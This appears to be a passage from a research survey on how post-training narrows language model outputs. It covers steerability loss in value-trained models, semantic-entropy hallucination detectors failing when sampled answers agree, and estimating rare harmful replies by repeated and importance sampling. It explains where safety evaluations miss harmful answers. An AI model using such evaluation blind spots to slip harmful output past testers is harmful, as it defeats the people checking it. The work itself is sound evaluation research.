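A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random responses do. With embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 between random responses. This gives a score of 0.91, which makes the models look almost interchangeable, but they look quite distinct with a measure of shared phrases, which gave a score of 0.34.

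The trend over time also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with whole-response embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by matching sentences. The distance changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them.

Individual models did become more repetitive by most measures. The distance between a model's own responses changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. This supports the general finding that newer models vary less from one response to the next. However, the models in each family also changed in size and design, so post-training may not be the only cause.

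Embeddings can also miss differences that matter to a tester. One pair of responses from the study contained two models' explanations of a linear graph, a set of points joined in a single line. One explanation correctly gave the two endpoints one connection each. The other gave every point two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. Their embedding similarity was still 0.85 out of 1. A tester who used embeddings to flag unusual responses for review could easily have missed the incorrect explanation.

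## Models trained toward one value that stop following requests for the other

A model whose default answers are all alike may still answer differently on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a disagreement about values, and tracked the models' default answers and responses to instructions. Default collapse is their term for a model's answers concentrating on one view when the prompt doesn't ask for a view. In-context steerability is the ability to adopt a view when the prompt asks for it, and steerability loss is the weakening of that ability.

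A model can favor one value by default and still follow requests for the other, and it can also stop following those requests without its defaults narrowing. Suppose two models both suggest recipes with meat when nobody mentions a diet. When a user says they are vegan, one model switches to vegan recipes and the other keeps suggesting meat. Asking only for "a good dinner recipe" can't distinguish these models, however many answers are sampled, because the prompt doesn't mention a diet. The difference matters to developers because some defaults are meant to be overridden. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes defaults that users or developers can override, and a narrow default of that kind is acceptable only if overriding it works.

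### Six values with two sides each

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end, or pole, of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede:

| Dimension | One pole | The other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to leaders |
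| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave plans open | Plan in advance |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Time orientation | Favor past and present commitments | Favor future benefits |
| Indulgence | Limit enjoyment | Enjoy life freely |

The researchers did twelve training runs per model, training one copy toward each pole of each dimension. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on the chosen pole's answers, and also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They trained on 1,417 of the questions and held out the other 1,536, including every question about work or family, to check whether the effects spread to new topics.

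They varied the training pressure through the number of steps and through β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this report's notation, β ranged from 0.2 down to 0.001 for RLHF and from 2 down to 0.05 for DPO. (The paper uses the reciprocal, so its larger values mean more pressure.)

To measure steerability, they told the model to answer according to one value, even if it would prefer otherwise, and then did the same for the other value. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the requested answer both times. A model that chose at random would pass on 25% of questions, and one that always favored the same value would pass on none.

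### The default shifts first

Under fine-tuning, all three models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow instructions for the other side then declined. Dierking and colleagues also removed the answer options and had another model rate Llama-3.1's free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

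| Training updates | Steerable questions, multiple choice | Free-form answers, no instruction (7 = trained side) | Free-form answers, told to take the untrained side (7 = untrained side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

The models' free-form answers changed more slowly than their multiple-choice answers. After 1,314 updates, models told to favor the untrained side almost never picked its option, but their written answers still leaned toward it. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form steerability stayed high until the last two checkpoints. The free-form answers may have lagged because all the training used multiple-choice questions.

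The effects were about as strong on new topics. On questions about work and family, the final Llama-3.1 models chose the trained side 99% of the time by default, and only 1% of questions were steerable. The models had therefore learned a general preference for one side, at least within this set of questions.

After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time by default, at every penalty strength (β). It could still be steered on more than 80% of questions with the strongest penalty, but on fewer than 25% with the weakest. A test of default answers would have scored these models about the same.

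RLHF gave less consistent results. The trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 92% at β = 0.001, and multiple-choice steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In free-form answers, however, steerability fell with longer training at every β, and it ended lower at β = 0.1 (4.31) than at β = 0.001 (5.38). At both settings, the judge rejected about a third of the answers as malformed, so some of the loss may be general damage to the models.

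Disagreement among raters did little to prevent the shift toward the trained value. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the RLHF training questions, the default at β = 0.001 was still on the trained side 93% of the time. Reversing 45% of them lowered this to 70%. With a quarter reversed, the reward model still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, so the language model received almost the same signal as it would have from unanimous raters.

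Training used whole answer sentences, while the multiple-choice tests compared the probabilities of the letters A and B. Some trained models gave both letters a low probability, making the comparison less reliable. But steerability was also below 1% in the six Llama-3.1 models that still gave the two letters a combined probability of at least 80%, so this problem doesn't explain the fine-tuning result.

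### The recognition test

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell but won't give that answer. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one pole and asked the model which of the two answers matched it, making clear that they weren't asking for its own preference. A question counts as recognized if the model picks the matching answer for both poles.

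Recognition in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models fell from 76% to 11%. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Less often, a model recognized the right answers but didn't give them when told to, so outright refusal seems to explain only a small part of the loss.

But a failed recognition test doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the relevant knowledge. Before training, 88% of questions were steerable and only 76% were recognized, so on at least 12% of questions the model could follow both instructions and still fail the recognition test. After training, the recognition score was below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often gave the trained side's answer whichever pole the prompt described. They may have lost the ability to interpret the descriptions, or they may have learned to pick the trained side whenever the prompt offered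 two such options. The free-form answers favor the second explanation, since a model can hardly argue for a view without some knowledge of it.

### Bringing the other side back

Dierking and colleagues then took the final fine-tuned models and trained them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles. This training contained no instructions to adopt a view, but steerability rose above 90% after a small number of updates. These are the averages for Llama-3.1:

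| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | Balanced | 100% | 90% |
| Recognized questions | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free-form steerability, both sides (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default persisted in most runs, but the model trained toward past and present commitments chose that side only 35% of the time afterwards. Recognition training also made some models worse at writing, and one gave valid free-form answers to only 21% of questions.

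The quick recovery suggests that one-sided training mostly suppressed the ability rather than erased it. The improvement also carried over to free-form answers and new topics, which the recognition training didn't include. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the gain could come from practice on a closely related task.

Some of the recovery was probably new learning, too. The researchers repeated the experiment with survey questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, mostly disagreed. On the political questions, steerability began at 46%, fell to 31% after one-sided training and rose to 66% after recognition training. Since it ended well above where it started, recognition training can't have only restored what the model could do before.

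Whether an ability is suppressed or erased may depend on how long training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules. Their internal features still represented an omitted rule as equivalent to the remaining ones with the same meaning, and this equivalence broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

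A model's behavior and the features behind it change for different reasons. Training pushes the outputs consistently in one direction, so the change in behavior grows with the learning rate times the number of steps. The features degrade because of random noise in the updates, which partly cancels out, so their degradation grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the number of steps it takes to suppress a behavior and quadruple the number it takes to lose the features. Experiments at three learning rates fit this pattern.

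Luo and colleagues found something similar in a model that had learned English and French and was then trained only on English. It nearly stopped writing French well before 100 steps. If French text returned to the training data soon after that, the model recovered immediately. Once its features for French had begun to degrade, it relearned French much less readily. The models in the values experiment were probably still at the earlier stage, since they recovered quickly, although nobody examined their features in the same way.

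### Choosing the mix of views

Recognition training restores steerability but leaves the default mostly one-sided. For questions where developers want several views to appear by default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target mix of views, such as 50–50, and adds a penalty of strength γ to the RLHF objective for departing from it. For a single prompt, each view's share at the optimum is proportional to

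(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w, where w = γ / (β + γ)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce one view in 99% of responses, and the target is 50–50. That share falls to 91% if γ equals β, and to 61% if γ is nine times β. The relative probabilities of responses that express the same view stay as they were under ordinary RLHF, so training can still favor the best-written answer on each side.

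Estimating the mix for every prompt would take many samples, so the practical version pools answers across all prompts about the same value. A model could then meet a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one pole of one value and set a target mix for another. The rewarded pole became more common, and the KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

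### Evidence from released assistants

Companies train assistants with many objectives and kinds of data, including examples of following varied instructions, rather than only on multiple-choice questions with one favored side. Dierking and colleagues chose a one-sided signal so that they could attribute the loss to it, and they say the setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

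Released assistants respond to requests for different values. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on dilemmas such as security against personal freedom. They measured support for each of ten values when the model argued for the value, answered neutrally or argued against it. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, support was highest when the model argued for the value and lowest when it argued against it. This is good evidence against a general loss of steerability, but the test is easier than the multiple-choice one because a small shift in the right direction is enough to pass.

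Other comparisons do find losses. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from three families with their released instruction-tuned versions. Many of the tasks required a model to adapt to examples, for instance by predicting a person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general ability, it was worse in only 2 of 24. However, a model could get worse at learning a view from examples without getting worse at following explicit instructions.

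Assistants also have trouble playing bad characters. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), models' average score for staying in character fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues suspect safety training is the cause, but they didn't compare models with and without it. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) finds that alignment training after supervised fine-tuning substantially widens the gap between moral and immoral characters. Changing how the model selects words narrowed the gap considerably without further training. This again suggests that much of the ability was suppressed rather than erased.

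### Safety tests with neutral prompts

Suppose a model passes a safety test in which no prompt asks for a particular view or role. If the model is still steerable, a user may be able to get unwanted behavior by asking for it, and the test doesn't measure how often that would work. If the model is no longer steerable, the request may fail, but brief further training might restore the behavior. That would matter most for models that outsiders can fine-tune.

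The values experiment doesn't show how likely either outcome is for harmful behavior. Both answers to each question were reasonable, and the researchers didn't test whether safety training removes the ability to give dangerous instructions or whether recognition training would restore it. A steerable model could also be safe if it follows requests for different values but refuses harmful requests.

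Losing steerability can also make a model less safe. A hospital might tell its assistant to avoid uncertain options, but a model trained to favor flexibility could ignore the instruction. Evaluators would not see this with neutral prompts, because those prompts contain no instruction to be more cautious.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Neutral questions alone would have missed this bias, although they would have given a fair picture of ordinary use. From a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias, partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

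## Hallucination detectors that fail when every sampled answer agrees

Some detectors look for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing. If they all agree, the detector treats the answer as reliable, which is a mistake when training has made the model repeat one answer whether or not it is true.

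This is the most direct case of a loss of diversity making an evaluator's tool fail, but it concerns factual error, not harmful intent. A test for harmful replies looks for the replies themselves, so agreement between answers doesn't make it fail in the same way.

### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, a widely used detector of this kind, in 2023. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a second model checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

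semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 2 Melbourne | 1.03 |
| 9 Canberra, 1 Sydney | 0.33 |
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

The detector can't distinguish ten right answers from ten copies of the same wrong one. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), it also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

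Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. If every question in a set has an entropy of zero, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### Unanimous answers on TruthfulQA

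In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested the tuned model Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, in at most 40 tokens. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

Liu compared semantic entropy with token-level entropy, which needs only one answer. Token-level entropy applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for each next token and averages the results. It can be above zero even when all ten answers agree, because the model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer.

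| AUROC | All questions | One group | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.572 |
| Token-level entropy | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.587 |

The 0.500 follows from the arithmetic, so the 40% is the empirical finding. The 0.603 is a weak signal. Given one wrong answer and one right one, token-level entropy picks out the wrong one about 60% of the time. The score also depends on the grader. Over all questions, it was 0.571 with a grader that counted overlapping words and 0.599 with a small language model, which agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers on 77% of a sample.

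On grade-school math, token-level entropy did better, scoring up to 0.724. But answer length alone scored 0.849, and adding entropy to length brought almost no improvement.

### Counting the groups

Liu's main results come from grouping answers by spelling instead of by the implication test. Two answers go in the same group if at least 40% of the pairs of adjacent characters found in either answer appear in both. This can put contradictory answers together. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" share about two thirds of their pairs.

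Other ways of grouping give very different results:

| Grouping method | One group, all 790 questions | One group, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character pairs | 40% | 28.5% |
| Similar embeddings | 79% | 71.5% |
| Each answer implies the other | Not measured | 6% to 9% |

Liu calls character pairs the most conservative measure, but far fewer questions count as unanimous under the implication test. Liu explains that this test is too strict, because two answers can make the same point with different details, and then neither implies the other. That is plausible for long answers. But semantic entropy normally uses the implication test, and with it the detector scored only about 0.51 on these 200 questions, even though more than 90% of them had several groups of answers. Much of the detector's failure on TruthfulQA must therefore have a cause other than unanimous answers.

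The share of questions with one group also depends on the threshold, falling from 95.5% to 18% as the required similarity between embeddings rose from 0.70 to 0.95. Elsewhere the paper gives the opposite trend, which can't be right because a stricter threshold can only split groups. In another check, two embedding models produced a single group on 78% and 92% of 50 questions, but their group counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.03. This seems to be a reason to doubt that either model can identify which questions have uniform answers, although Liu takes it as independent confirmation.

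Longer answers also leave more room for differences. In a test of 50 questions, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 and 8% with 200.

### Base and tuned models

The 40% is therefore hard to interpret alone, and comparing models under the same grouping method is more informative. On the first 200 questions, all ten answers from Qwen3-14B's base model fell into a single group 1.0% of the time, and the average was 9.26 groups per question. For the tuned version, the figures were 28.5% and 3.58. Some of this gap may be an artifact, because a base model that rambles after answering would produce different characters each time. But the gap is large, and raising the temperature did little to close it. In a smaller test with five answers per question, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the tuned model's single-group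 share only from 42% to 38%.

Other tuned models kept much more variety:

| Tuned model | Questions with one group | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr-7B | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Tülu 3's 0.5% is one question out of 200. These models differ in size, training data and method, so the table can't show which of these matters, but it shows that post-training doesn't always make a model's answers unanimous. Liu sensibly recommends measuring each model's single-group share before trusting a detector that relies on disagreement.

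Liu, an independent researcher working alone, tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Leading assistants might do better or worse.

### Repeated errors in other studies

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure. The researchers collected errors that a tuned model repeated in its greedy answer and all 15 samples, using the implication test to compare answers. They also collected errors that varied between samples, and mixed each kind separately with correct answers. Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varied errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

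A score below 0.5 means the detector rated errors as safer than correct answers. This can happen because the repeated errors were selected for being consistent, so they have almost no entropy, while correct answers sometimes vary. The high scores on varied errors show that the detector works well when a model's uncertainty leads its sampled answers to disagree.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models gave varying wrong answers far less often, but repeated the same wrong answer about as often, or slightly more often. The detector would therefore miss a larger share of larger models' errors. Tan and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show that tuning caused the repetition.

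The problem also appears when models answer questions about a given passage. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that disagreement among them becomes informative again.

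*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions and concludes that post-training amplifies confident hallucinations. This supports the link between tuning and misplaced confidence, but the paper doesn't test detectors based on sampling because it uses greedy decoding.

### Which training stage is responsible

Liu blames DPO for the loss of variety, on the basis of two lines of models with a public copy from each stage:

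| Line and measure | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, questions with one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, average groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, questions with one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3, average groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

The last Tülu 3 model also went through reinforcement learning. We can't tell from these numbers whether DPO in particular is the cause. Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight, and its average number of groups fell about equally at both stages. In Tülu 3, fine-tuning reduced the number of groups, and the later stages reversed most of that drop.

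As described earlier, the Olmo 3 Think models lost most of their variety during fine-tuning, and Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. On TruthfulQA, the base model gave an effective 3.8 different answers out of 16. For the Think models, this fell to 1.8 after fine-tuning and 1.5 after DPO. For the Instruct models, it was 3.4 after fine-tuning and 2.0 after DPO. The grouping problem affects these results too. On the same questions, their entailment-based measure of disagreement was 0.97 for the base model and 0.99 for the finished Think model, so by that measure the Think models lost no variety.

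Both accounts could be true, because DPO can only remove variety that remains after fine-tuning. The amount it removes depends on the DPO data and settings, and Tülu 3 suggests that this amount can be very small.

For a detector, though, the amount of variety matters less than whether agreement still tracks accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by drawing 50 answers per question, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, on questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

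Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, from half a billion parameters to about 70 billion. Many tuned models were not, and were typically overconfident. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B with the Zephyr recipe, the base and fine-tuned models were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

Suppose a base model gives its most common answer to each of 100 questions 70% of the time, and that answer is right for 70 of the questions. The chance that ten samples all give the most common answer is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so on average fewer than one of the 30 wrong answers would look unanimous. Now suppose tuning raises the share of each most common answer to 99% without changing which answer it is. The chance of ten matching answers rises to 90%, so a detector that looks for disagreement would miss about 27 of the 30 errors, even though the model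 is no less accurate than before.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why the stages differ. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples both penalize a model for giving low probability to the text it should produce. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could reduce that penalty by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers. Training should therefore remove such gaps between confidence and accuracy, as long as the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives, which don't guarantee this. The last step of the argument is partly conjecture, but it fits the exception they found in mathematics, where even base models became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step and couldn't predict their final answer in advance.

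This suggests another way to reconcile the two findings. Fine-tuning may remove a lot of variety but still leave a detector usable, if the model's sampled answers come to agree mainly where they are right. DPO may damage the detector more while removing less variety. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring both variety and calibration at every training stage of several model lines.

Even if a model is calibrated across a whole dataset, agreement among its answers is misleading when the most common answer is a popular misconception. This happens even before post-training. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are chosen to mislead, the Olmo 3 base model answered 10.0% of questions correctly with one greedy answer but 8.6% when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers. The finished Think model's score also fell, from 8.6% to 6.9%.

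### Checking with a second model

Token-level entropy adds only a little on unanimous questions, so an evaluator needs other evidence. Tan and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that predicts from a model's internal features whether an answer is right. When they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, it scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on repeated errors, much better than semantic entropy but worse than its scores on varied errors.

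They then had a second model read the answer and trained another probe on that model's features. Combining the two probes raised the range to 0.79–0.88. A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

The second model's features alone can perform almost as well as both models' features combined, which matters when an evaluator has no access to the internals of the model under test. When Llama-3.1-70B checked repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, Llama's features alone scored 0.874, Qwen's alone scored 0.825, and the two combined scored 0.879.

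## Asking safety-trained models the same harmful question 10,000 times

Unlike those detectors, a test for harmful replies can still work when most of a model's answers agree, as long as the tester draws enough of them. Angell and colleagues ran such a test on five open, safety-trained models, using 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT, such as a request for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

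### One answer against 10,000

Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of about 3.1 million sampled answers per model. A small language model scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and answers that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
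|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B would still score 74% if each of the requests counted had produced only one harmful answer, and then only about 0.007% of its answers would have been harmful. The column is roughly the share of requests whose query risk is above one in 10,000. A request with exactly that risk has a 63% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and a request with a tenth of that risk has a 10% chance.

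The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. This would happen if Qwen had a moderate risk on a few requests and Llama had a very small risk on many. Llama would then be safer than Qwen when users ask once or a few times, but less safe when someone keeps asking.

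Greedy answers also hid large differences between models. Qwen and Phi-4 were only two requests apart on the greedy test, but after 10,000 samples Qwen had answered more than twice as many requests harmfully as Phi-4. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. That is enough to catch prompts on which a model often switches between refusing and complying, but ten samples with no harmful answer are compatible with a query risk of up to 26%.

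### Thick and thin tails

Harmful answers remained in the tail of all five models' output distributions. The selection equation predicts that these answers keep some probability, but they were also common enough to find by repeated sampling. A developer who checked one greedy answer per request would have seen Llama-3.1-8B fail on five requests and missed more than 220 others that it sometimes answered harmfully.

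But the tails differ greatly. For 82% of the requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, compared with 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. By the rule of three, a request with no harmful answers has a query risk below about 0.03%. That is a strong result for a model that anyone can download, and suggests that some training makes harmful answers much rarer, even over thousands of tries. The models also differ in size and pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which part of Olmo's development caused the difference.

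Angell and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't show how thick each tail was before safety training. They also didn't measure how varied the answers were, so their results don't connect the remaining risk to a loss of diversity. Other studies address some of these gaps.

### Safety and diversity by training stage

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the Olmo 3 models from each training stage, which Karouzos and colleagues had used to measure diversity. The safety test drew one answer to each request in SORRY-Bench, a set of about 440 harmful requests. Put side by side, the two studies give:

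| Olmo 3 model | Diversity, as a share of the base model's | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 39.0% |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 38% | 8.9% |
| Think, finished | 38% | 7.6% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 62% | 3.0% |
| Instruct, finished | 34% | 3.9% |

All four tuned models were much safer than the base model. Instruct after fine-tuning had the lowest unsafe rate and was also the most varied of the four. Its later training removed almost half of its remaining diversity without making it any safer.

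The rise from 3.0% to 3.9% is about four requests, which could be chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) ran SORRY-Bench five times on the same models, and the results varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions. However, on a second benchmark, AILuminate, Instruct's unsafe rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8% over the same stages, so at least some of the rise is probably real.

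The RL-Zero models, which skipped fine-tuning and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, for the model rewarded for following instructions, to 55.7%, for the one trained on general tasks. Training can therefore make a model much safer or less safe with little effect on its overall diversity.

These comparisons have two gaps. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on ordinary tasks such as story writing and programming, not on harmful requests. Sampling one answer per request measures average safety, so a model could score better on this test and still have a thick tail of harmful answers.

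Narrowing and safety are closely linked when requests are harmful. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes safety training as concentrating a model's answers to harmful requests on a few kinds of refusal. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found unsafe answers to more requests when they drew more answers or made the sampling more varied. But low variety is reassuring only if the model consistently refuses. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found that less varied answers to adversarial prompts were associated with more harmful output.

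There is also some evidence on base models from outside the Olmo family. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 75% of 20 harmful prompts, while the safety-trained version's greedy answers were harmful for 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests. The prompts and judges differed, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. (The base model's 75% looks like the trained model's 74% after 10,000 samples, but the second figure needs only one harmful answer per request.)

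*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared probabilities directly and found that a tuned Qwen model gave a harmful completion a much lower probability than its base model did. Safety training also seems to do more than add refusals, since *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fully aligned models, including Olmo, produce far less harmful content even when they don't refuse. None of this work measures the tail of rare responses before and after safety training, which would take thousands of samples per request from both versions of a model.

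### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and measuring a risk of one in a million would take far more. Importance sampling is cheaper. The tester draws answers from an altered model in which harmful answers are more common, then corrects for the alteration. It is the same correction that made it possible to estimate the one-in-77,000 path length in the network example. For k answers to one request,

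estimated query risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose only one answer is harmful, and the original model gives it 0.01% of the time while the altered model gives it 20% of the time. Each time it appears in the altered model's samples, it counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 of a harmful answer. About 100 of 500 samples would be harmful, so the estimate would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's true rate. If the tester had drawn the 500 samples from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

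In this ideal case, ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise. Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the altered model and achieved a smaller reduction, needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on leading but harmless questions that invited flattery or made-up facts, and it helped most where the bad answers were rarest.

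Real savings are smaller because a request can have many harmful answers, and the altered model doesn't make them all more common by the same factor. Suppose there are two, A and B:

| Harmful answer | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006% | 20% | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.004% | 0.01% | 0.4 |

The true risk is 0.01%. In 500 samples from the altered model, B is missing 95% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.006%. When B appears, that one sample adds 0.4 / 500, or 0.08%, which makes the estimate almost nine times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a tester who runs the procedure once will usually get too low an estimate.

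In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn that altering a model to make a rare event more common can concentrate its outputs on a few easily found versions of that event, so the tester's tool loses diversity too. They developed a method that tries to limit this and tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. These tests used small models and events such as the appearance of particular words, so they don't show that the method works as well for harmful answers.

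Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples. If one of those is harmful, the 95% interval for the true risk runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. They also excluded requests with no harmful answers from the check. Their smallest estimates, including a risk of 5 in a trillion, have therefore not been directly confirmed.

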